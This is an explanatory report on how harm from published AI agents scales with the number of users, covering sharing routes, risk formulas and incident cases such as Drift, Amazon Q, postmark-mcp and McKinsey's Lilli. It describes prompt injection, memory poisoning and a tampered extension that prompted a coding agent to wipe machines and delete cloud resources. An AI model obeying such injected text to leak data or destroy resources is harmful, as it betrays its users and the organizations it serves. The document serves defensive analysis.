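# Publishing AI agents to many users: how harm scales, and what review, permissions and withdrawal can do about it

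## How an agent gets from its builder to thousands of users

An AI agent is a language model that someone has equipped with instructions, data and tools so that it can carry out tasks, such as answering a customer's email, updating a sales record or filing a repair ticket. The person who creates and configures it is its builder (Microsoft says "maker"). Publishing an agent means making it available to other people, whether a few teammates, a company's whole staff or the staff of many companies. Builders no longer need to be programmers, and publishing often takes a few clicks. Companies like this convenience, but it also means that a faulty or hijacked agent can reach many people before anyone with security training has looked at it.

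Building agents this way is already common at large companies. More than 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had active agents made with Microsoft's low-code tools in November 2025, according to Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026). The figure comes from Microsoft's own usage records and doesn't show how heavily companies rely on these agents. A company counts if it has one agent in production that one person used once in 28 days, or that ran once by itself. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for keeping track of them. Agent 365 also imports agents from other companies' platforms, such as Salesforce and Amazon, and a registered agent may have thousands of users or only its builder.

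### What an agent consists of

Building an agent can take little work, as with ChatGPT workspace agents, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026 for companies and universities. The builder describes a job, ChatGPT drafts a plan, and the builder picks tools, tests the agent on a sample request and presses "Create". In OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), Ankur Bhatt of the software company Rippling describes a sales consultant there who built an agent without engineers. The agent researches customer accounts, summarises recorded sales calls and posts briefings on each deal in the team's Slack room.

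Such an agent has several parts, and most products offer roughly the same ones:

- The model, which does the reading, reasoning and writing. It is usually a general-purpose model that thousands of other agents also run on.
- Instructions, in ordinary language, that describe the agent's job and how to do it.
- Knowledge files, such as a price list or a staff handbook, that the agent can consult.
- Connectors, the links through which it reads from or acts in other systems, such as email or a customer database. OpenAI calls these apps.
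- Skills, packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability.
- MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. A company can write its own or use somebody else's.

Workspace agents can also keep a memory between runs and start on a schedule, with nobody present.

Some of these parts matter much more to security than others. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that what an agent can reach in practice depends on the permissions in the connected systems, the connectors and actions that administrators have enabled, and whose account the agent logs in with. It does not list the wording of the instructions. A builder who writes "only discuss refunds" changes what the agent will usually do, but if the connector opens the whole customer database, the agent can still read all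 of it.

Attackers use that gap. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of its builder's. This works because a language model reads its instructions and documents as one stream of text, with no dependable way to tell a command from quoted material. Microsoft's Defender security researchers give the example of an agent that sends email and lets the model fill in the recipient and message as it runs. Injected text can direct the agent to email internal data to an outside address.

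The standard defence against this is least privilege, a rule much older than agents. Under it, a program should have only the access its task requires, so that whoever takes control of it gains as little as possible. An agent with more access than that is over-permissioned.

The trouble usually follows a pattern that security engineers call the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. The attacker doesn't have to break into the protected system, because the program already has access. Agents are naturally suited to this role. Microsoft points out that when an agent runs on its builder's account, every user inherits the builder's permissions, so a clerk who cannot open the salary table can ask an agent that can open it.

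### From private draft to marketplace

Microsoft 365 and ChatGPT both let an agent's audience grow in steps, but they give the decisions to different people.

An agent starts out private. Any employee with Agent Builder, the simplest of Microsoft's building tools, can make one, and the default setting is "Only you". In ChatGPT Enterprise, workspace agents were off at launch, so an administrator had to enable them first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists four permissions that an administrator can then give to a role: to run agents, to build them, to publish them in the company's directory, and to publish agents that carry their own login to other systems.

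The builder can then share the agent through a link. In Microsoft 365, builders can share with named people and groups or with anyone in the organization, and by default no administrator takes part. Administrators can limit sharing to certain employees or forbid organization-wide links, but Microsoft notes that agents already shared stay accessible after a new restriction. Sharing an agent can also widen access to its data. When builders share with specific people, they can have Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, share the agent's SharePoint files with them too, and those people keep access to the files even if they later lose the agent. ChatGPT's equivalent of the organization-wide link is the setting "Anyone at [organization] with the link". Owners can also share with a group, whose new members get the agent automatically, or connect the agent to a Slack channel, where it can respond to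 every message.

A link that works for anyone in the organization has, in principle, the same audience as the company catalogue, and one person can reach that audience by pasting the link into a busy channel. Yet agents shared this way don't appear in the catalogue. Microsoft's usage reports count them under "User", separately from the "Your org" agents that an administrator has approved.

A catalogue is a company's internal list from which employees pick agents. In Microsoft 365, the builder submits an agent and an administrator publishes or rejects it. Microsoft says employees cannot see the agent until it is published. The builder can keep changing the version behind the shared link, while the administrator manages the version in the catalogue. In ChatGPT, an administrator instead decides which roles may publish, and a builder with such a role can publish an agent to the directory from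 the agent's own settings. OpenAI (2026) added this control over roles on 28 May.

Pre-installing an agent removes the employee's choice as well. A Microsoft 365 administrator selects an agent, assigns it to everyone or to certain groups, and reviews the permissions it requests. In the procedure Microsoft describes, the administrator also consents to those permissions for the organization. The agent is then ready without any action by its users. Administrators can also pin up to three agents for each user, and users cannot unpin them, according to Topedia's *Microsoft 365 admins can now pin Copilot Agents for their users* (2025). Microsoft itself pre-installs its Researcher and Analyst agents.

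OpenAI's counterpart works on plugins, not on workspace agents. A plugin can bundle skills and connected apps, and OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* treats installing a plugin and granting access to its apps as separate decisions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), administrators have been able to install plugins, up to 25 at a time, for the whole workspace or for particular roles since October 2026. The same notes announce that OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, its older form of shareable assistant, and direct GPT owners to plugins. Much of what employees once shared as GPTs will therefore move into a format that an administrator can install for everyone.

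Agents can be distributed most widely through a marketplace, a store or registry where outside publishers offer agents or agent add-ons. For Microsoft's marketplace, a software company submits its agent, Microsoft checks it against certification policies, store guidelines and "responsible AI" tests, and an administrator at each customer then enables it. Microsoft accepts agents from its developer toolkit and, in preview, custom agents from Copilot Studio, its fuller building tool. It accepts none from Agent Builder, so an agent that an office worker quickly builds there can reach a whole company but not the store's customers. Microsoft says builders can also publish Copilot Studio agents to public websites, mobile apps and Facebook.

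Outside publishers can reach ChatGPT's users by several routes, but none of them distributes workspace agents. Developers have been able to submit apps for review and listing in a directory inside ChatGPT since December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025). A separate OpenAI Marketplace, in beta since September 2026, sells partner companies' software to large customers, who sign a contract with the partner. OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* (November 2026) announced Business Agents, through which eligible American online shops and services can deal with ChatGPT's users. OpenAI puts the number of users at 1.2 billion a week.

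### Three ways a published agent can be dangerous

A publisher may build an agent, or an add-on for one, that is malicious from the start, intended to steal data or gain initial access to a system, and write a description that makes it look useful. Marketplaces are the obvious place for this because they accept submissions from strangers, but a disgruntled employee or someone with a stolen staff account could do the same inside a company. Such a publisher expects the agent to be reviewed and has prepared for it.

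Another agent may be sound when its builder publishes it and fall under an attacker's influence afterwards, which no check before release can detect. Microsoft's AI security report *Cyber Pulse* calls these "double agents". Its real-world example is a fraud campaign that used memory poisoning, which means planting false or manipulative entries in an AI assistant's stored memory to steer its later answers. The report does not describe an agent that one employee had published to others, but the method carries over to any agent with a memory. According to OpenAI, workspace agents keep a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT but one memory per channel in Slack, so a poisoned entry would affect only one user in ChatGPT but could affect everyone in a Slack channel. An attacker might also take over the account of a colleague with editing rights and publish a new version to people who already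 trust the agent.

The remaining danger comes from honest builders who configure an agent badly. Microsoft's Defender researchers list ten mistakes they keep finding in customers' agents. Builders share an agent with the entire organization because that is the quickest option. They turn off the login for a test and forget to turn it back on, or paste a password into the agent's logic while fixing a fault. They leave the company, and the agent keeps running with nobody responsible for it. Reviewers are most likely to catch this kind of danger, because the builder has no reason to hide anything and many of the mistakes are visible in the settings. In practice the kinds of danger overlap. A builder may make an honest mistake by letting a model choose an agent's email recipients, which an attacker can then exploit by injecting an address.

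### Microsoft's help desk agent

The Defender researchers open their list with an invented case, and Microsoft does not object to its first steps. Someone on a company's support team builds a help desk agent with simple instructions. The builder then connects it to one of the organization's databases through an MCP tool, so that it can pull relevant customer information from internal tables and give better answers.

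The builder then decides, without asking anyone, that the agent does not need a login because it is only for internal use and the data belongs to employees. The agent goes live, the security team gets no alert, and nobody reviews it.

Microsoft's researchers say this small agent already carries more than half of their ten risks, but they do not say which. Some are clear from the story. The agent has no login, it has an MCP tool that nobody has reviewed, and its audience seems to be the whole company. Another risk follows, because without a login the agent cannot check what each user may see, so it has to query the database with a fixed account, quite possibly the builder's own. This makes it a confused deputy, and anyone with the link can use it to query the customer tables without having to trick it. That includes people outside the company if the agent is reachable from the internet, so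 the audience is larger than the builder thinks.

It is unclear how common such agents are. The researchers write that readers "might be surprised how often agents like this exist", but they give no count, and Microsoft sells the security product they recommend for finding them. The story is still believable, because no step in it requires bad intent or unusual carelessness. Copilot Studio does recommend requiring a login, and it warns a builder who chooses "No authentication" once while designing the agent and again when publishing it. But both warnings go to the builder, who in this case has already considered requiring a login and decided against it.

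## Why harm grows with the number of users

Suppose that an agent like Microsoft's help desk example does something harmful only once in a very long while. If ten people use it, they may never see it happen. If 10,000 people use it, some of them probably will, because the same small chance comes up a thousand times as often. A simple formula puts numbers on this, where a run means one task that the agent carries out for one user:

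Expected harmful runs = N × r × q × T

The expected number of harmful runs is NrqT, where N is the number of users, r is how many runs each user starts per day, q is the chance that a run causes harm, and T is the number of days until someone withdraws the agent. The values here and in later formulas are illustrations, not measurements. If each user starts two runs per day, one run in 100,000 causes harm, and someone withdraws the agent after 30 days, then ten users start 600 runs, and the expected number of harmful runs is 0.006. With 10,000 users, there are 600,000 runs, and the expected number is six.

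The builder's testing will rarely reveal such a fault. Someone who tries the agent 100 times before publishing it has a one in a thousand chance of seeing the harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this gap between testing and use. They start from a more general formula, in which each request has its own chance of producing a bad output. The chance of at least one bad output in n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They found that much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest chances. So q is an average over many nearly harmless requests and a few risky ones, and a larger audience is more likely to send a risky one.

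Jones and colleagues used this to forecast failures that a test had not yet produced. They estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each test request, fitted a curve to the ten riskiest requests, and extended it to a larger number of requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such rough forecasts are still better than treating a test without failures as proof of safety. These forecasts covered instructions for making dangerous substances, given by Claude models that are now several generations old, so they don't provide a value of q for office agents.

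### Where q and T come from

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines two measurements that come close to the terms of the formula. The "unsafe action rate" is the share of test scenarios in which an agent breaks policy, and "time-to-contain" runs from the start of an incident until someone or something stops it. If an attacker takes over an agent after publication, time-to-contain is the right T, since the agent did no harm before then. T is longer for an agent that was unsafe from the start, because it includes the days before anyone knew the agent was unsafe.

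The unsafe action rate in tests differs from q, the chance of an unsafe action in an ordinary run, because testers fill their scenarios with attacks. *Securing AI agents* (joonwoo, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, reports that 4–5% of simulated attacks succeeded against a sample fitness coach agent, and calls this a strong result for an agent that handles little sensitive data. The test measured only how often attacks succeed, so estimating q also requires knowing how often the agent meets one. If one run in 5,000 contains an attack and 5% of attacks succeed, q is one in 100,000.

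How often the agent meets an attack may depend on N, since attackers gain more from an agent that many people use. Researchers call the older version of this idea the popularity hypothesis. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025) describes criminals' incentive to attack popular products, and cites studies in which widely used open-source packages often had more reported bugs and vulnerabilities than obscure ones. Those counts are ambiguous, because popular packages also have more people looking for bugs. If q does rise with N, the formula understates the danger of large audiences. For example, if q grew with the square root of N, a thousand times as many users would mean about 32,000 times as many harmful runs.

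This effect is probably stronger in public marketplaces than inside companies, where outsiders may not know which agents are popular. It doesn't apply to faults that occur without an attacker, such as quoting prices from an outdated list.

### Whose data is at risk

The formula counts harmful runs, but the damage from each depends on whose account the agent uses.

An agent that uses end-user credentials works through the account of the person asking and can reach only what that person can. Each new user therefore adds data that an attacker could reach through the agent. Colleagues can often open the same files, so the hundredth salesperson adds far less than the first finance director.

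An agent with shared credentials uses the same account for every user, either the builder's own or a service account. The data at risk is the same for ten users as for 10,000, but more people can misuse it. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance professional in healthcare raises this problem with patient records.

If each of N users misuses the agent with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, that is about 1% for ten users, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. Dishonest employees account for only part of p. Microsoft's Defender researchers warn in *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) that people who don't know what an agent is for may trigger sensitive actions by accident, and that an attacker with very little access could use a widely shared agent as an entry point. They also point out that administrators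 can limit how many people a builder may share with, which caps N.

Blast radius is the usual security term for how much damage one compromise can do, but it doesn't always account for the number of users. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines it as the set of resources an agent can reach within its permissions and its remaining risk budget. By that definition, an agent with a fixed login has the same blast radius whether ten people use it or 5,000, so the measure can't help a company decide how widely to share the agent. It is still useful for limiting what a hijacked agent can do. The paper proves that if each agent in a chain passes on no more permission and budget than it holds, no agent further down can have a larger blast radius than the one above it.

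As joonwoo notes, marketplace software often serves all its customers from shared infrastructure. If an agent is sold this way, a prompt injection flaw could let an attacker cross from one customer to another, so each new customer adds both data to steal and people who might steal it. If the flaw let an attacker cross from any customer to any other, there would be 90 possible routes of attack among ten customers and 9,900 among 100.

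### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing an agent takes about the same effort however many people will use it, but the harm that review prevents grows with the number of users. So review is worth the effort once an agent has enough users.

Let u be the share of submitted agents that are unsafe, and c the share of those that a review catches. Let h be the expected loss per user of an unsafe agent, and K the cost of one review, including the delay to builders whose agents were fine. A review stops an unsafe agent with probability c × u, and each time it does so it saves h × N. It therefore pays when

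c × u × h × N > K

Suppose that 5% of agents are unsafe, that a review catches 60% of them, and that an unsafe agent does $20 of harm to each user. The review then prevents an average of 60 cents of harm per user. If the review costs $600, it saves more than it costs when an agent has more than 1,000 users.

The first formula relates the $20 per user to the harm from each harmful run. If all the harm comes from the 5% of agents that are unsafe, and q averages one in 100,000 over all agents, then q for an unsafe agent is one in 5,000. Each user of an unsafe agent starts 60 runs in 30 days, of which an average of 0.012 are harmful, so $20 per user means about $1,700 per harmful run. Withdrawing unsafe agents after 15 days instead of 30 would halve h and raise the threshold to 2,000 users. A company that can find and withdraw bad agents quickly therefore has less need to review agents before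 publishing them.

The inequality also supports using more than one kind of check. An automatic scan that costs $3 and catches only a tenth of unsafe agents is worth its cost for an agent with more than 30 users. A company could sensibly scan nearly every shared agent and reserve human review for those with many users.

The value of c is easy to overestimate when the reviewer is another AI model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that review works because the people who write, check and attack a program overlook different things, and that this advantage shrinks when similar models do all three jobs. It also cites evidence that a model used as a judge favours models that resemble it. If this similarity cut c from 60% to 30%, the threshold would double to 2,000 users.

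Shared credentials change the calculation because the loss is no longer a fixed amount per user. Suppose misuse of an unsafe agent would expose a customer database once, at a cost of D. The review then pays for itself when c × u × D × [1 − (1 − p)^N] > K. If D is $100,000 and the other values stay the same, this happens above about 220 users. If D is $20,000 or less, a $600 review never pays for itself, however many users there are, because the loss can happen only once. So for an agent with a fixed login, the value of the data behind the login can matter more than the number of users.

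### How published risk scores treat the audience

Several organizations have published scoring systems for agents, and they disagree about whether the number of users belongs in the score.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), designed for agents that companies build themselves, gives the number of users a large effect on an agent's risk tier. A company rates its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, data sensitivity and reversibility. One dimension is blast radius, rated 1 for a single user or small scope, 2 for a team or department, and 3 for an enterprise-wide or public-facing agent. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier, whose recommended controls include third-party validation. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging cannot hide one serious risk.

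The rule is simple to apply, but its results can differ from those of the cost calculation. An agent that reads the canteen menu to all 10,000 employees goes into the top tier, although h is close to zero and an expensive review would be a waste. The rule works better as protection against too little review, when a company underestimates h because an agent looks harmless.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, comes closer to the formula. It says its method multiplies four dimensions: system criticality, autonomy, access permissions and "impact radius". In a product, a very low value on one dimension lowers the whole score, as it would for the canteen agent. Cutting an agent's permissions also lowers the score by more points when its impact radius is large.

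OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, takes another approach and leaves the number of users out of its scoring system for agents. The system starts with a flaw's severity on the standard ten-point scale for software vulnerabilities, then adds an amount based on ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory. A flaw with a severity of 8.0, in an agent that scores 5 out of 10 on these features, comes out at about 9.0 if attack code exists and the agent has no effective protection. With the same inputs, the score is the same for ten users and for 10,000. Multiplying the score by the number of users would not fix this because, as OWASP warns, the difference between two scores does not correspond to a fixed amount of money or damage. A company that uses the system to decide which flaws to fix first has to consider the number of users separately.

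### When everyone is hit at once

The expected number of harmful runs doesn't show how they are spread over time. Suppose two agents each have 10,000 users and an expected six harmful runs a month. One makes unrelated mistakes and produces about six harmful runs nearly every month. The other has no harmful runs in 99 months out of 100, and in the remaining month a bad update causes 600. A support team can handle six complaints a month, but 600 at once may be more than the team, the company's customers or its insurers can handle.

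Losses cluster like this when failures are correlated, meaning that whatever makes one agent fail tends to make others fail too. Researchers often call this problem "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each organization that uses it and still leave society worse off when all of them adopt it, because the organizations then make the same errors.

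Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show why adding more agents doesn't solve this. If each agent's deviation from the right action has variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' deviations is ρ, the variance of the average deviation is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the left-hand term shrinks because independent deviations cancel out, but ρσ² stays the same and sets a floor. Ross and colleagues put seven language models through 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of their decisions that the gap between price and true value did not explain. The floor was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and coming from the same company made no significant difference.

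In simulated markets, correlation did no damage by itself. When the models had accurate information, prices followed true value more closely as more of them took part. When they all read the same misleading commentary, the error rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Ross and colleagues tested only trading and say that other fields remain an open question. Still, users of a published agent share its instructions, files and connectors as well as its model, so a wrong price in its files reaches everyone who asks about that product.

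Insurers worry about the same pattern on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that hits many companies at once. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Kalinich co-wrote, names dependence on a few model providers as a source of such losses. It includes a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* stresses that this is not a forecast, and notes that AIUC, the company behind the study, sells insurance for AI agents and gains if the market grows.

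Clustering is a reason for a company to set its threshold for reviewing an agent below the break-even point. In the inequality, a 1% chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a certain loss of $10,000, but a small company that could not survive a $1 million loss should not treat the two as equal.

### One shared agent or many private ones

None of this means that people are safer if everyone builds their own agent. The 10,000 employees still have work to do, and if they can't use a shared agent, many will make one, often without any security review. The useful comparison is therefore between one reviewed agent for everyone and, say, 1,000 unreviewed agents with ten users each. With the same illustrative values as before:

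| | One reviewed agent | 1,000 unreviewed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10 each |
| Unsafe agents in use | 2% chance that it is unsafe | about 50 |
| Loss from an unsafe agent | $200,000 | $200 |
| Expected total loss | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of review | $600 | none |

The shared agent is cheaper on average, even including its review. Reviewing all 1,000 private agents to the same standard would cost $600,000, far more than the losses it would prevent. But the private agents do better in the worst case. They almost always cost the company roughly $10,000, while the shared agent usually costs nothing beyond its review but occasionally costs $200,000.

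That advantage depends on the private agents failing independently, and there is good evidence that they would not. Most would run on one of a few models, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt can trigger every agent built on the same model. Spreading the agents over several models would not make their failures fully independent. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, five coding agents running on 23 models wrote 48 versions of one program, and many of the versions failed together. In *CARI* (2026), one kind of attack through a malicious software component succeeded in 95% of 3,000 trials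 against coding agents on five different models.

The private agents would still differ in what they can access. If an injected instruction works on all 1,000 of them, an agent connected only to a team calendar can leak only that calendar. Separate, narrow permissions limit the worst case more than separate builders do.

Variety can also make matters worse if the variants are weak. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) simulated attacks on computer networks and found that running different software on different machines did not necessarily make the network safer. Whether it did depended on how vulnerable each version was. They studied ordinary software, but the finding is relevant to home-made agents, since many of their builders know little about security.

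With a large audience, somebody may also notice a fault sooner, in which case T depends on N. If users recognise and report one harmful run in ten, an average of ten harmful runs happen before the first report, whatever the size of the audience. An unsafe agent with 10,000 users, at one harmful run in 5,000, produces four harmful runs a day, so the first report comes after two and a half days. If the company needs another day to withdraw the agent, the total is about 14 harmful runs, compared with 120 over 30 days. An equally unsafe agent with ten users would take almost seven years to produce its first report, which would lead the company to one faulty agent out of about 50.

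This argument rests on reasoning, not measurement, and applies only to harm that users can see. People complain about a wrong price or a missing ticket, but they usually can't tell that an agent has also sent their question, and the customer record it looked up, to an outside address. A large audience gives no early warning of such leaks, and the number of harmful runs keeps growing with N until someone checks the agent's activity or the stolen data turns up elsewhere.

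## Cases in which one compromised agent or add-on reached many users

The formulas above use invented values to show how harm could grow with an agent's audience. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 provide some real figures. Attackers stole data from customers of the chat agent Drift and money from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A fake email tool secretly copied its users' messages, though the only public estimate of how many is a guess. Amazon shipped programmers hostile instructions, which failed to run, and a security firm showed it could get into McKinsey's internal assistant.

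### Drift's stolen access tokens

Salesloft sells Drift, a chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these businesses linked Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support requests. The link used OAuth tokens, which let one program access another without a password. Salesloft's systems held tokens for many customers. Anyone who stole them could enter those customers' Salesforce accounts without sending the chat agent a message.

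Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) in August that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025).

The tokens gave the attacker access to whatever each customer had connected to Drift. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker exported large volumes of Salesforce records and then searched them for passwords and cloud keys. The attacker also used tokens for a related product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could not reach other accounts at the same companies because nobody had connected them to Drift.

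The intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September 2025, according to the investigation summary in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker got into the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code, explored it for months, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. The thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Some customers had connected Drift to other programs with their own keys, which Salesloft could not cancel, so they had to revoke those keys one by one. In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

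Cloudflare, a network and security company that used Drift on its website, published a timeline of the theft of its data (Cloudflare, 2025). The attacker logged in on 12 August, spent several days working out how the data was organized, and on 17 August copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the problem on 23 August, six days after the theft.

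Other customers lost less. Palo Alto Networks lost mostly business contacts, sales account information and basic case data, according to its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025). Elastic, a software company, found that the breach had exposed one email account but left its Salesforce records untouched.

Customers could have blocked much of this by accepting Drift's token only from the internet addresses that Drift uses. Salesloft says that Drift's traffic comes only from a known set of addresses, and the attacker logged in to Cloudflare from addresses outside it. Cloudflare recommends this kind of restriction, together with least privilege, which means giving each tool only the access it needs. A chat agent that passes visitors' questions to a support team probably doesn't need to export every past case.

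### Amazon Q's tampered update

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent that programmers can add as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. In July 2025 Amazon distributed a version of the extension, 1.84.0, that contained an attacker's code. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, does not give the number of installations.

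A coding agent can run commands on its user's computer, which may also hold logins to the company's cloud services. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the attacker's code started Amazon Q with a prompt to produce commands that would wipe the computer and delete cloud resources. The attacker relied on the agent to do the damage with access users had already given it.

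The tampered version was available for about six days. According to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*, the code entered the project on 13 July, Amazon released it on 17 July, and security researchers raised the alarm on 23 July. The attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater", according to CyberInsider.

AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from running, so it did no damage. None of Amazon's own checks had stopped it. AWS traced the tampering to a GitHub token in its build system that had too much access. The attacker used the token to change the extension's public code, and the release process included the change automatically. A read-only token would have prevented this, and a rule requiring a second person to approve every change before release might have too. A customer's review could not have helped much,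 since anyone who examined the extension in June would have found nothing wrong.

Amazon stopped offering version 1.84.0 but could not remove it from computers that already had it, so AWS asked customers to update. A year later, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed an unrelated flaw in software shared by the Amazon Q plugins for four code editors, so the flaw affected all four. A programmer who opened and trusted a malicious project could run its commands without meaning to.

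### The fake Postmark server

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In September 2025 someone published postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. It was an MCP server that let an AI assistant send email through Postmark. Koi, the security company that exposed it, found that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server.

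Koi admits that its estimate of the audience is rough. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and treated each of those as a separate organization sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gave 300 organizations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Paubox puts total downloads at 1,643, which fits Koi's weekly figure if the package had been online for little more than a week. The dates in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) also suggest this, with the first upload on 15 September and the malicious version on 17 September. So the package was probably not the long-trusted tool that Koi describes. The estimate of 300 organizations may well be too high, because some downloads come from automated systems and some users download more than one version.

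The server's access was narrower than Drift's because the added line copied only the emails that an assistant sent through the server, though these can include password resets, invoices and internal memos. The malicious version was on npm for two weeks at most. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but copies that people had already installed kept forwarding email until someone removed them. Koi names no victims, so the amount of email stolen is unknown.

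Postmark says that it had nothing to do with the package, that its service was unaffected, and that it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. It says an impostor built up trust over 15 versions in order to abuse it. Koi also calls the package an impersonation, but wonders whether a genuine developer had a change of heart. Checking with Postmark would have exposed an impostor before anyone installed the package. A company that approved a particular version and examined every update before accepting it would have been safe in either case.

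### McKinsey's internal assistant

The consulting firm McKinsey built an assistant called Lilli for its staff, who use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare client work. According to McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change*, a team built the first version in about five weeks in 2023, let 200 people try it, and opened it to all employees by October. By 2026 more than 43,000 people could use it, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*.

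CodeWall, a security start-up, aimed its AI agent at McKinsey on 28 February 2026 without giving it a login. The agent found 22 addresses through which programs could send requests to Lilli without authentication. One of them had an SQL injection flaw, a decades-old kind of mistake that lets an outsider insert database commands into an ordinary request. CodeWall says its agent could read and change the whole production database within two hours. Its founder told The Stack that the AI usage cost $20.

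CodeWall reported that the database held 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts, or about 800 messages per account. An assistant that stores its conversations builds up such an archive as more people use it, even if it has no access to other systems. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* compares Lilli with an exposure of Sears customer data, where logging every interaction made an ordinary mistake more serious.

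The same database held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how it answers. CodeWall argues that an attacker could have rewritten them with one command, for example to distort financial advice or remove safety rules, and every consultant who relied on Lilli would have received the altered answers. CodeWall did not try this and says it limited its access to what it needed to confirm the flaws.

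McKinsey (2026) replied that it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, which an outside forensics firm supported, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized person had accessed client data. CodeWall had also listed 728,000 file names, but a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk". McKinsey's statement does not mention staff messages or the system prompts.

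Outsiders cannot easily establish how far CodeWall got. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish the exact commands it used. CodeWall was also looking for customers for this kind of testing. McKinsey's quick repair suggests the flaw was real, but the case shows exposure, not a known theft. Lilli had been in use for more than two years, though the flaw may be newer.

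Requiring a login at all 22 addresses would have blocked the route CodeWall's agent used. Storing the system prompts where Lilli's search function could not write to them would have limited the damage if someone got in anyway. Both are ordinary precautions for any web application. Rehme, Piontek and Marx, who tested another company's assistant after reading about Lilli, also warn that the worst flaws often lie in the systems around the model and have nothing to do with prompt injection.

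### Binance's internal AI tool

Binance lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026 in a theft that involved one of its own AI tools. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarizes the company's incident report but doesn't say how many employees used the tool or what access it had. The case is therefore a weaker example of the effect of a large audience than the others, but it shows how an attacker can use a company's internal tool as one step in an attack.

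The attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but by then the attackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, held several rounds of interviews and sent him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and the internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves withdrawals. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

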